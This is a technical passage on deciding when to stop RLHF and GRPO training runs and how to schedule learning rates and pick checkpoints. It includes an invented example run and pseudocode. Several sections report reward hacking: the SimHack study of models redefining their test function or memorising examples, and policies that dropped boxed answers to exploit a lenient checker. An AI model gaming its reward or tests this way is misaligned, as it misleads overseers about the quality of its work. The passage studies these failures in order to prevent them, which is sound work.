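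Stopping a flat run does little harm, since a plateau is a good reason to stop. But the rule can't distinguish a flat run from one that is improving slowly. If quality rises by 0.02 points per evaluation and each result has a standard error of 0.045, about four in ten runs would still show two declines in a row within ten evaluations.

Counting consecutive declines can also miss a real fall. If the scores are 2.00, 1.90, 1.93, 1.82, 1.85 and 1.74, quality is clearly dropping, but each small recovery resets the count.

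Both problems come from ignoring the size of the change. A better rule compares each result with the best so far and counts it as bad only if it is lower by more than a margin. The margin has to be wide because the best of several noisy results is usually above the true value. The highest of ten results from a flat run averages about 1.5 standard errors above it. With a margin of three standard errors, or 0.13 points for 500 prompts, and a patience of two, fewer than one flat run in ten would be stopped within ten evaluations.

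The margin also delays the stop when quality really does fall. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the peak gain is 1.79 points. If the peak comes at step 200 and the engineer evaluates every 40 steps, then without noise, a rule that counts two declines would stop at step 280. Quality is more than 0.13 below the peak at steps 320 and 360, so the margin rule would stop at step 360. The extra 80 steps use computing time, but little quality is lost as long as the engineer can go back to a checkpoint from near the peak.

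Stopping rules have been tested in supervised learning. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) compared 14 of them on 1,296 training runs of small neural networks. They included margin rules, which stop when the error exceeds the lowest so far by a set percentage, and rules that stop after a set number of successive rises. Stopping at the first rise was a bad rule, because one error curve had 16 local minima before serious over-fitting began.

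Stopping at a margin of 2% reached the lowest error of any rule in 72% of the runs. Waiting for three successive rises did so in 63%, despite training for 26% longer. But their average test errors differed by only about 0.3%, and Prechelt recommends counting rises when the aim is the best average result and the network over-fits noticeably. Slower rules of every kind gave networks that were about 4% better for four times the training time. The case for a margin in RLHF therefore rests mainly on calculations about noise, because these experiments support it only weakly and used validation sets with correct labels, which RLHF lacks.

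A more formal alternative is a statistical test that stays valid no matter how often an engineer checks the results. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) mentions the always-valid e-process, which researchers have used to decide when an AI system has enough evidence to release an answer. An engineer could use it to test whether a held-out score has really fallen. A rule with a wide margin and a little patience is cruder but much easier to set up.

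### Fixed budgets

Many teams choose the number of steps in advance. In 2023, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models for 200 to 400 PPO iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop within that range. In *A Long Way to Go*, a run of 200 steps took about 32 GPU-hours. A team can do a few trial runs of that size to find a suitable length.

A budget found this way can beat a more complex rule if the runs are alike. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared stopping rules on nine runs of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger teacher model's probabilities for each token. Stopping every run at step 40 of 260 gave a mean accuracy of 33.13%, and choosing the best step for each run with hindsight gave 33.23%. A rule based on how far the student's divergence from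 the teacher had fallen stopped at step 49 on average and gave 32.14%. But step 40 was also chosen with hindsight, and according to the paper, it may not suit other pairs of models.

The flat top of Gao and colleagues' curve is another argument for a fixed budget, since stopping within 20% of the right step loses only about 2% of the gain. But a better reward model moves the peak later, and a larger policy may reach it sooner, as it did in Raychev and colleagues' experiments. A different learning rate changes how far the policy moves in a given number of steps. Any of these changes makes the old budget unreliable, so anyone who makes one should repeat the trial runs.

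### KL ceilings

If a lower learning rate makes the policy change more slowly, the policy takes longer to reach a ceiling on the KL distance, so a run that stops at that ceiling gets more steps without any change to the rule.

De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, applied such a limit after training. They trained Llama 2 with PPO to continue short prompts in a given combination of styles, such as informal and negative, and discarded every run that ended with a KL distance above 20. In their experience, larger distances were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

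That number doesn't transfer to other projects, because it comes from policies that continued the first four words of a sentence and were rewarded by classifiers for each style. A team has to find its own ceiling in a trial run by checking the KL distance at which people or a strong judge stop preferring the newer answers. It has to repeat this for every new reward model, since the reward model's quality largely determines where the peak lies.

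A ceiling on drift also cannot detect faults that develop with little drift, such as flattery. It works best as a signal to examine the model more closely, or as a backup in case the other tests fail.

### Forecasting the end of the run

A forecast would let the engineer plan the length of a run instead of waiting for a signal. Ghosh and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO. All four reward curves had much the same shape. About 70–80% of the total gain came in the first fifth of one pass over the data, and there was little left to gain after 70–80% of the pass. The paper suggests that all the curves may follow

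R(t) = R_max × (1 − exp(−t / M^0.3))

where t is the training time, M is the model's size and R_max is the level at which the reward saturates. By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.34 times as long as one with 3 billion to reach the same share of its maximum. The formula also agrees with the advice on when to stop. If three quarters of the gain comes in the first fifth of the pass, 99% of it has come by the 70% mark.

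Fitting the formula to the early part of a run gives an estimate of R_max, and training can then stop when the reward reaches, say, 95% of that estimate. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how large the errors in such forecasts are. The formula's curve rises fastest at the start, whereas the measured curves rose slowly at first, so including the first few steps would distort the fit.

A bigger limitation for RLHF is that the formula predicts only when the reward will level off. A team can use that forecast to avoid wasting computing time, but not to determine when further training starts to do harm. With a learned reward model, the reward may never level off, and rewards computed by a program can also keep rising for a long time. In one run described in *What Broke & Why*, such a reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Even if the reward does level off, true quality may have peaked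 long before.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast the harm itself, in this case reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a loophole. Their models learn to write programs in an environment with a known flaw. In most runs, the model could define its own version of the function that tests its program. In the rest, it could pass by memorising the examples shown in the problem. They forecast the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploit the flaw.

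For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack, or neither, instead of simulating the language model. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and updates them. It estimates from a few real runs how strongly each kind of answer changes the probabilities, including those for other problems. It can then simulate a run with different settings many times with almost no compute.

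The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings. The average error was 11.3%, or 12.9% without the one combination that had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached the threshold in the time available. The predictions ranked the combinations fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of the larger model under each combination to predict the next five gave a larger error, 23.5%, because the onset varied so much from run to run.

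Because of this variation, one trial run that reaches step 200 without trouble does not guarantee that the next run will. Deng and colleagues also predict the step before which only 20% of runs reach the onset, which is a better basis for a budget than the median.

Some of their findings would be useful without the simulator. Hacking began earlier with more answers per prompt, presumably because the policy was more likely to find the flaw by chance. It also began earlier when training started with the easiest problems. The starting model's rate of hacking poorly predicted when hacking would begin. When the team used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings.

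This method would be difficult to apply to RLHF because it needs a program that recognises hacks. An engineer can write one to detect a modified test function, but there is usually no reliable detector for answers that are slightly too long or too flattering. If there were, the engineer could stop the run as soon as it detected an increase in such answers. Onset as defined also comes too late to be a stopping point, because half of the answers are already hacks by then.

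### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably prevents the true reward from falling. The paper describes a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that situation. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, and a policy earns more reward by moving in that direction.

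The proxy reward and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them. Nobody knows the true reward, but suppose the engineer is confident that the angle is at most θ. The rule is to stop before the first update for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × L

where L is the most proxy reward that a policy can gain per unit of distance, by moving straight in the proxy's direction.

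For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops once the policy gains less than half of the possible reward per unit of distance. At that point it is moving at more than 60° to the proxy's direction. A true reward that lies another 30° away on the far side would be at more than 90° to the movement, so further training would lower it. Early in training this can't happen, because the policy moves straight along the proxy. Later it runs into limits, since no action can have a probability above 1, and has to turn aside. (The paper's pseudocode appears to have the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone who implements the rule should follow the formula in the theorem.)

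Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, settings and proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them without the rule, and in none with it. But using the rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising.

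A language model's situations are all the texts it might have written so far, and there are too many of these to compute the full list of frequencies. The engineer can estimate the list from samples, but this takes a lot of compute and the result is noisy. The engineer also needs a value for θ, which could be estimated from expert judgements. If the true angle is larger than this value, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is much smaller, training stops far too early.

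The idea behind the rule is still useful. It requires a minimum gain in reward for each unit of movement, and that minimum rises as trust in the reward model falls. In RLHF, the nearest practical equivalent is the slope of the score against the square root of the KL distance. An engineer who doubts the reward model could stop when the slope falls to half its early value, and one who trusts it could wait until the slope falls to a fifth. This version is unproven, and it could not replace a held-out score because the slope stayed nearly constant past the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

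### One run under three rules

The following run is invented, so its true quality is known. The engineer evaluates the policy every 40 steps with a held-out reward model on 500 prompts, and the standard error is 0.045. The guard metric is a mathematics benchmark with 1,000 questions. All gains are measured in points from the start of training.

| Step | Training-score gain | Held-out gain | Mathematics | True gain (hidden from the engineer) |
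|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.0% | 0 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 62.3% | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 61.8% | 0.75 |
| 120 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 62.1% | 0.98 |
| 160 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 61.9% | 1.07 |
| 200 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 61.5% | 1.12 |
| 240 | 1.94 | 1.17 | 61.6% | 1.15 |
| 280 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 61.2% | 1.16 |
| 320 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 60.9% | 1.14 |
| 360 | 2.36 | 1.05 | 60.4% | 1.09 |
| 400 | 2.47 | 1.02 | 60.1% | 1.00 |

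Read literally, the rule *stop when a benchmark falls* ends the run at step 80, where the mathematics result is 0.2 points below its starting value, a difference of two questions out of 1,000. The true gain at that step is 0.75.

One rule is to stop after two declines in the held-out score. The score falls by 0.01 at step 160 and again at step 200, so the run ends at step 200. Both declines are noise, and true quality is still rising. If the engineer keeps the checkpoint from step 120, which has the highest held-out score so far, the true gain is 0.98.

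*Under this rule, training stops after two results more than 0.13 below the best so far.* The declines at steps 160 and 200 are too small to count. The best result is 1.20, at step 280, so the limit is 1.07. The results at steps 360 and 400 are below that limit, so the run ends at step 400. The checkpoint from step 280 has a true gain of 1.16.

A plateau test on the training score would not have ended the run, because the score was still rising at step 400. It had gained 0.23 points in the last 80 steps, or 9% of its total rise. The mathematics result fell by 1.9 points overall, which is within a margin of 3 points, but its steady decline after step 240 would be worth investigating.

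The margin rule found the best policy but took twice as many steps as the rule that counts declines. Its checkpoint is 0.18 points higher in true quality than the other rule's, so people would prefer it about 54% of the time. A team short of computing time might reasonably accept the earlier stop. The literal benchmark rule loses more quality, since people would prefer the best checkpoint to the one from step 80 about 60% of the time.

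A complete rule combines the tests, because each of them covers a different failure:

```
BEFORE TRAINING
  evaluate the starting policy several times
  noise  = standard deviation of its held-out scores
  margin = 3 × noise
  best   = average held-out score
  low = 0, flat = 0

AT EVERY EVALUATION
  save a checkpoint

  # damage to other skills
  if a guard metric is below its starting value by more than its margin:
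      evaluate it again
      if it is still too low: STOP

  # over-optimisation
  if held-out score > best:               best = held-out score, low = 0
  else if held-out score < best − margin: low = low + 1
  else:                                   low = 0
  if low = 2: STOP

  # plateau (skip during the first two smoothing windows)
  gain = smoothed training score − starting score
  rise = smoothed training score − its value one window ago
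  if rise < 0.05 × max(gain, minimum gain): flat = flat + 1
  else:                                     flat = 0
  if flat = 2 and gain ≥ minimum gain: STOP or lower the learning rate
  if flat = 2 and gain < minimum gain: PAUSE and look for a fault

  # backstop
  if steps ≥ budget or KL distance ≥ ceiling:
      PAUSE and have people or a strong judge compare checkpoints
```

The numbers 3, 2 and 0.05 are starting points. A team with records of earlier runs can apply the rule to them and see where it would have stopped each one. It can also test how much the stopping point depends on chance. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) did this for models that train on their own output. It redrew the data for each round 1,000 times, applied the stopping rule each time and counted how often the rule stopped at the same round. For RLHF, the team would redraw the evaluation prompts. If the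 stopping point varies by hundreds of steps between draws, the evaluation needs more prompts or the rule needs a wider margin.

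## Lowering the learning rate instead of stopping

If the training score has levelled off and the model still works, the engineer can lower the learning rate and let the run continue. Smaller steps suppress the random walk at a plateau much more than they slow learning, but they only delay over-optimisation.

### What a lower rate does to each danger

Each update, including one made with Adam, moves the parameters by a distance proportional to the learning rate α. If n updates point the same way, they move the parameters a distance proportional to αn. If they point in random directions, the typical distance is proportional to α√n, and its square to α²n.

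For small changes, the KL distance grows with the square of how far the parameters move, so each noisy step adds an amount proportional to α², the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes noise-driven growth a hundred times slower. If noise adds 0.05 nats per step at the full rate, 200 steps at a plateau add 10 nats, compared with 0.1 nats after the cut.

Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten makes learning ten times slower. Over ten times as many steps, the policy can move as far in a useful direction as before, while noise adds only a tenth as much variance. Making batches ten times as large at the original learning rate would have about the same effect. Either method needs ten times as many answers.

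A cut can also raise the score slightly. In directions that affect the score, the reward pulls the policy back after a random step, so the policy jitters around the best point instead of wandering off. For plain gradient steps, a simple model gives

variance of the jitter ≈ α × σ² / (2h)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient and h measures how sharply the reward falls on either side of the best point. A tenfold cut makes this variance ten times smaller, so the score may rise a little even if the policy has learned nothing new. Settling takes about 1/(αh) steps, ten times as many as at the full rate. Skills that the training prompts don't exercise get no such pull, so a cut slows their decline but does not repair them.

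Lowering the learning rate only slows over-optimisation, because the policy still moves along the same curve. In the invented run used to compare stopping rules, true quality peaked at step 280 with a gain of 1.16 and fell to 1.00 by step 400. If the engineer had cut the rate to a third at step 280, the policy at step 400 would have been roughly where it otherwise was at step 320, with a gain of 1.14, and the gain would have fallen to 1.00 at about step 640. The cut leaves more time to notice the decline, but stopping at step 280 would have given a better model with less compute.

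### Common schedules

Most schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak. The first updates are the least reliable, because Adam's averages rest on only a few gradients and PPO's value model still predicts poorly. After the warm-up, the simplest schedule keeps the rate constant. Linear and cosine decay lower it over a planned number of steps T:

linear: rate at step t = α × (1 − t/T)

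cosine: rate at step t = α × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

Cosine and linear decay are both common in GRPO. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) combines cosine decay with a warm-up over the first tenth of the steps. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) uses a warm-up of the same proportion, followed by linear decay to zero. Neither paper presents its schedule as a tested choice.

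The following table compares schedules with the same peak rate and number of steps, ignoring warm-up. Directed movement is the distance the policy travels if all updates point the same way.

| Schedule | Directed movement | Noise variance | Does the engineer need to know the run's length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | No |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then linear to zero | 90% | 87% | Only when the decay begins |
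| Cosine to zero | 50% | 38% | Yes |
| Linear to zero | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| Halving after each quarter of the run | 47% | 33% | No |

Linear decay halves the total movement, so a fair test compares it with a constant rate of half the peak. Otherwise decay may look better only because the constant rate was too high.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a constant learning rate after a short warm-up for PPO and GRPO. Its best argument is that nobody knows in advance how long a reinforcement learning run will last. A decay schedule that is too short brings the rate to zero while the policy is still learning, and one that is too long won't have lowered the rate much by the time the run ends. If engineers still want decay, the guide suggests decaying the rate linearly over more steps than they expect to need and stopping early once the metrics level off.

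The guide also argues that rates around 0.000001 are already so low that further decay would make the updates invisible. This can happen if the program stores the parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, checked a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found that a single update at such rates left 87% of the parameters unchanged. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.000001 is lost in rounding. Singh and colleagues kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters for the updates, and with that copy even a twofold change in the rate made a clear difference. An engineer should check that the program keeps such a copy before cutting the rate.

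### Halving at fixed intervals

Anthropic's 2022 runs on regularly refreshed preference data halved the learning rate every 100,000 samples. The team did not report a separate test of this schedule, but its effect on the rest of a run is easy to calculate. Relative to one interval at the full rate, the intervals after the first halving move the policy by at most

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

and add a noise variance of

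1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

Halving the learning rate at fixed intervals is a gradual way of stopping. If the rate halves every 100,000 samples, all the samples after the first 100,000 can together move the policy at most as far as the first 100,000 could, and they add a third as much noise, however long the run continues. By sample 400,000, the policy has used up seven eighths of the movement that was left after the first 100,000.

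Repeatedly halving the learning rate limits how far the policy can move in total, so it can also limit over-optimisation if the interval between halvings is short enough. If quality peaks after 200 steps at the full rate, halving every 100 steps brings the policy close to the peak but never past it. With halving every 150 steps, the policy could move as far as it would in 300 full-rate steps, which by Gao and colleagues' formula loses 11% of the gain. To choose the interval, an engineer therefore needs a rough idea of where the peak lies, just as for a fixed budget. If the interval is too short, the policy nearly stops moving before it has learned what it could.

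### Letting the run set the rate

The engineer can keep the learning rate constant until a plateau test passes and then lower it, which requires no estimate of the run's length. Kutalev and Markoff recommend this alternative to stopping. It fits the random-walk account best, because the rate stays high while there is a signal to follow. But as with stopping, the test may never pass during over-optimisation.

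The rate can also follow the KL divergence between successive policies (not the distance from the reference model), measured before and after the updates on a batch. For small steps this divergence grows with the square of the rate, so a suitable correction is

new rate = old rate × √(target divergence / measured divergence)

The learning rate halves when the target is 0.01 nats and the measured value is 0.04. A target of 0.01 nats per action is common in control tasks. Applied to each token of a 300-token answer, it would allow 3 nats per batch, which is far too much for a run that should end within tens of nats. A better target is the value the team measures during a healthy stretch of its own run.

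A KL-adaptive learning rate guards against sudden large changes, but it may not fall at a plateau. Random steps can change the policy as much per batch as useful ones, which keeps the measured divergence near its target. The rate may even rise, because once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step, the same parameter change alters its probabilities less. An engineer who uses this method should let it lower the rate but never raise it above the planned schedule.

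### How much the rate matters

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows that a learning rate can be too high or too low. In its 80-step GRPO runs, a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached 47.8% at step 30 and then fell to 37.2%. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy was still rising when the run ended at 45.4%. The middle rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, gave the highest final accuracy, 52.6%.

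By step 30, the fastest run had nominally moved about as far as the middle run did in all 80 steps (30 × 3 = 90 against 80), but with more than three times the noise variance (30 × 9 = 270 against 80). Its accuracy was then 4.8 points lower than the middle run's final accuracy. One would expect this gap if noise had reduced accuracy, but a single comparison can't establish the cause.

The slowest run ended with an entropy of 0.516, compared with 0.143 at the chosen learning rate, so its policy had not finished learning. If an engineer lowers the rate while entropy is still high and falling, the next plateau may likewise reflect only the lower rate rather than the end of learning.

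Lian compared a learning rate of one millionth with a higher one in PPO, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on number puzzles. At the higher rate, accuracy rose sooner but fluctuated more, and entropy fell faster. These results suggest starting with a high rate and lowering it later, but Lian did not test whether doing so gives both faster early progress and steadier training.

### The controlled test of decay

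Singh and colleagues ran that test by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using 24 random seeds for each schedule. They took one Adam step per batch of eight answers to each of eight prompts, with no KL penalty. Each run lasted until the policy had generated 12.25 million tokens, which took roughly 600 steps. They measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems with eight sampled answers each, and the starting model got about 22% right.

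| Learning rate | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Constant, 1 millionth | 42.0% |
| Constant, 2 millionths | 38.8% |
| Linear decay from 2 millionths to zero | 42.4% |

Decay beat the higher constant rate by 3.5 points and was ahead in 23 of the 24 seeds. But it was only 0.4 points better (95% interval −0.5 to 1.2) than the lower constant rate, which matched decay's average rate. Decay therefore shows no clear advantage at the end of the run once total movement is equal. Averaged over the first half of the run, though, it was 2 points ahead of even a method that trained at the lower constant rate on better-chosen prompts.

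The higher constant rate reached 39% less than a third of the way through the run and then stalled. Its best average result was about 40%, so keeping the best checkpoint would not have closed the gap with the decaying rate. Training at lower rates produced a better policy than the high rate ever did, which is the strongest argument for cutting the rate at a plateau instead of stopping. The argument is indirect, because the decay began at the start of training and followed a fixed schedule, so it was not triggered by a plateau.

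The right learning rate also depends on the model. Raising the constant rate from 1e-6 to 2e-6 increased final accuracy by 1.9 points for Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it by 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Singh and colleagues tried only one decaying schedule, on one model and without a warm-up, and another peak rate might have done better.

These runs also contain a small case of over-optimisation. The standard checker expected a boxed final answer but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box, and some policies gradually stopped boxing their answers. With Qwen3-0.6B at a learning rate of 1 millionth, boxing dropped markedly in only one evaluation within the normal training budget. At 2 millionths, on the same seeds, it did so in 49 of 408 evaluations. In other runs at the lower rate that trained for twice as long, it did so in 33 of 396. Doubling the rate and doubling the training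 length therefore had similar effects, as one would expect if the rate mainly determines how soon over-optimisation appears.

Decaying the learning rate did not help with this problem. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the problem appeared in 16 of 408 evaluations both under decay and at a constant rate of 1e-6. It disappeared when Singh and colleagues rewarded only boxed answers, even at the doubled rate. If the reward is at fault, correcting it is more useful than lowering the learning rate.

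### High rates when there is little left to learn

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation much like a plateau. Its 4-billion-parameter agent operates simple web pages and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The agent solved 49.1% of 55 test episodes when it always chose its most probable action. It did worse when it sampled its actions, as it does in training, so training had few better attempts to reinforce.

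At constant learning rates of 3×10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁶, the agent's performance stayed within noise of where it started. At 1×10⁻⁵ its success rate fell to 33.3%, and at 2×10⁻⁵ it fell to zero. The failed agents mostly produced invalid output and almost never tried to cheat the reward. Gan and colleagues did not divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so high learning rates can cause this failure even without that normalisation.

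They then added a warm-up over the first 15% of training, followed by cosine decay. With peak learning rates of 8 and 15 millionths, performance dipped and then recovered to about its starting level. With a peak of 20 millionths, runs still ended at 0% and 32.7%. No schedule produced a reliable gain on these tasks. On other tasks, which left more room for improvement, two runs at 5 millionths gained 14 and 22 points. Of two runs at 10 millionths that differed only in their random seed, one gained 18 points and the other lost 6.

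The scaling rules can't fully predict the harm from training. The learning rate controls how far the policy moves, but the harm also depends on the direction. With a KL penalty, the agent kept its original performance even at a learning rate of 20 millionths, with the same outcome in all 55 episodes, although its parameters moved about twice as far as those of the agents that collapsed.

### Rate schedules and KL-based stopping in PPO

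Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, tested PPO on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a robot walk, with ten seeds each. PPO learned some tasks only with both linear learning-rate decay and advantage normalisation. Decay lowered the average KL divergence between successive policies but left occasional spikes. Normalisation removed the spikes but didn't lower the average. So a run that needs normalisation for stability can also use decay to limit the noise at a plateau.

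Rao and colleagues also tried ending the updates on a batch as soon as the KL divergence passed a limit, then continuing the run with new data. This slowed learning significantly, did not always improve the result and raised the average divergence. A penalty on exceeding the limit worked better, because it corrected the step that had gone too far. Stopping early on a batch probably matters less in RLHF, where PPO usually takes one to four steps per batch, than in their experiments, where it could take 320.

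### What carries over to reward models

All five language-model and control experiments used checkable rewards or the reward built into a simulated environment, not a reward model trained on human preferences. The findings on speed and instability should carry over to RLHF, because they concern the size of the updates. The case for lowering the learning rate at a plateau may even be stronger in RLHF, because learned rewards more often give responses nearly equal scores, and normalisation magnifies the small differences between them.

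The recovery that Gan and colleagues observed may not carry over to RLHF. Their reward measured success directly, so it could guide a damaged agent back to good performance once the steps became smaller. A reward model that overrates a bad behavior will keep reinforcing it at any learning rate. The experiments also didn't test the two run-dependent methods, which are cutting the learning rate at a plateau and tying it to the KL divergence between policies.

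### Lowering the rate in place or going back

If the held-out score and the guard metrics have not degraded, the engineer can lower the learning rate in the current run. This keeps everything the policy has learned, and it takes effect immediately because Adam's averages are computed from gradients, not past learning rates. In PPO, it makes sense to leave the value model's rate unchanged at first so that the value model can catch up with the slower policy, which reduces the noise in the advantages.

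If a skill has declined, restarting from an earlier checkpoint is safer than continuing at a lower learning rate, which would repair the skill slowly, if at all. Restarting at a lower rate repeats some of the training with less noise. But if the held-out score fell because of a fault in the reward model, it will probably fall again in the new run, only more slowly, so the engineer should correct the fault before restarting.

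Restarting also requires the optimizer's state. Without it, Adam's averages start at zero, and its bias correction makes the first step move almost every parameter by the full learning rate. A typical step at a plateau is about a quarter as long. If the team did not save the optimizer's state, a short warm-up prevents this large first step.

### A procedure for cutting the rate

No experiment has established how much to cut the learning rate. Cutting it to a third is a reasonable starting point. This makes noise-driven KL growth nine times slower, while the engineer needs only three times as many steps to find out whether anything is left to learn. After a tenfold cut, the same check would take ten times as many steps.

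1. Keep the rate constant after the warm-up until the plateau test passes and the score has made its minimum gain.
2. Compare the held-out score and the guard metrics with their margins. If the held-out score has fallen while the training score is rising, stop. If a guard metric has fallen, go back to a checkpoint from before the decline and resume at a third of the rate.
3. If everything is intact, save the policy and the optimizer's state, and lower the policy's rate to a third in place.
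4. Make the windows of the plateau test three times as long. Otherwise, the test may pass only because the policy now moves more slowly. If the windows covered 20 steps, use 60 and wait for two of them, or 120 steps. Keep evaluating the held-out score and the guard metrics at the old interval.
5. If the held-out score has risen by more than two standard errors of the difference, continue until the next plateau and cut once more. If it has not, stop.
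6. Stop at the plateau after the second cut. Because each stage lasts three times as long as the one before, it can move the policy just as far, so the limit on total movement under fixed halving doesn't apply here.

Waiting in step 4 uses more compute. At the GPU time per step in *A Long Way to Go*, 120 more steps would take about 19 GPU-hours. If they raise the score by 0.1 points, people would prefer the new answers only about 52% of the time. A team that considers this gain too small for the extra compute should stop at the first plateau.

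## Choosing which saved version to keep

A stopping rule with patience acts only after quality has fallen, so the last version is rarely the best. In the invented run used to compare stopping rules, the margin rule ended training at step 400, but true quality had peaked at step 280. The engineer has to pick a better version from the saved checkpoints, and their scores are often too noisy to be the only basis for choosing.

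### What to save

Because quality changes little near its peak, ten evenly spaced checkpoints will usually include a good one. More frequent saves mainly help after a sudden collapse, when the engineer wants to resume from just before it.

Disk space limits how much a team can keep. At two bytes per parameter, a policy with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. Resuming training exactly also requires the 32-bit copy of the parameters and Adam's two running averages, which take another 84 gigabytes. A reasonable compromise is to save the parameters at every evaluation but keep the optimizer's state only for the last few evaluations, enough to cover the rule's patience.

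Saves and evaluations should fall on the same steps. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) trained models on mathematics and programming problems and evaluated them every 20 steps, but saved them every 50 or 100, and some runs saved nothing. In the mathematics runs with Qwen3-4B, the best results came at steps 620, 660 and 680, while the regular saves fell on multiples of 100. This mismatch matters little when comparing methods, but a team that wants to release its best model needs a save from the step where it performed best.

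### Why the top score is too high

Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and that each measurement has a standard error of one point. Some will score above 60% by luck and some below. The highest of the ten will average about 61.5%, so whichever checkpoint wins looks 1.5 points better than it is. This is selection bias, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates:

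| Equally good checkpoints | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors. If all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, an easy set of prompts raises all their scores together, and only the remaining noise affects which checkpoint scores highest.

Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality varies among them with a standard deviation of τ and the measurement error is σ, the genuine share of the lead is on average

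τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ and σ both at one point, the best of ten checkpoints scores about 2.2 points above the average, and half of that lead reflects higher true quality. If true quality varies by only half a point, which is plausible near a flat peak, only a fifth of the lead does. The top-scoring checkpoint is still the best choice, but its score is a poor estimate of its quality.

### Drawing up a shortlist

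Some checkpoints should be excluded regardless of their score, such as those that fail a guard metric or produce repetitive text. In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model that edits the software around a coding agent, including its instructions and control loop. They saved the model every 10 steps and counted how many of 99 validation problems the agent then solved. They excluded one checkpoint because its entropy had collapsed.

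With one of the two agents that Zhang and colleagues tried, step 60 scored highest, at 52.5%, but the trained model's entropy had fallen to 0.066, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.59 at steps 10 to 50. They therefore kept step 10, which had scored 49.5%. The difference is three problems, and a single score on 99 problems has a standard error of about 5 points, so excluding step 60 lost very little. They report no result for step 60 on their test problems, so we don't know whether excluding it helped. A team that wants to use such an exclusion should set the threshold before it looks at the scores, because otherwise it can find a reason to reject any checkpoint it doesn't like.

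The engineer can then rank the remaining checkpoints by held-out score. True quality usually changes slowly from one evaluation to the next, so averaging each score with its two neighbours reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.7 while barely distorting the scores. Any checkpoint within two standard errors of the best is a reasonable candidate. In the invented run, the held-out gain was highest at step 280, at 1.20, and two standard errors of the difference are 0.13. Steps 240 and 320, with gains of 1.17 and 1.12, are therefore also candidates.

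### Comparing the finalists blind

People or a strong judge can now compare the finalists' answers to the same prompts. The answers should be unlabelled and in random order, because an assessor who knows which checkpoint is newer may favour it.

It also helps to sort the prompts by task type beforehand. Suppose one checkpoint wins 56% of comparisons on general chat but only 40% on summaries. If 80% of the prompts are chat and the rest are summaries, its overall win rate is 52.8%, which looks like a small improvement even though the checkpoint is much worse at summaries. Kutalev and Markoff found a split like this when they compared their trained model with its starting point.

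Results by task type need more data, however. If 400 comparisons cover eight types equally, each type gets 50, and its win rate has a standard error of 7 points. The chance that at least one of the eight will fall two standard errors below an even split by luck alone is about one in six. A bad result on one type is therefore a reason to collect more comparisons of that type before rejecting the checkpoint.

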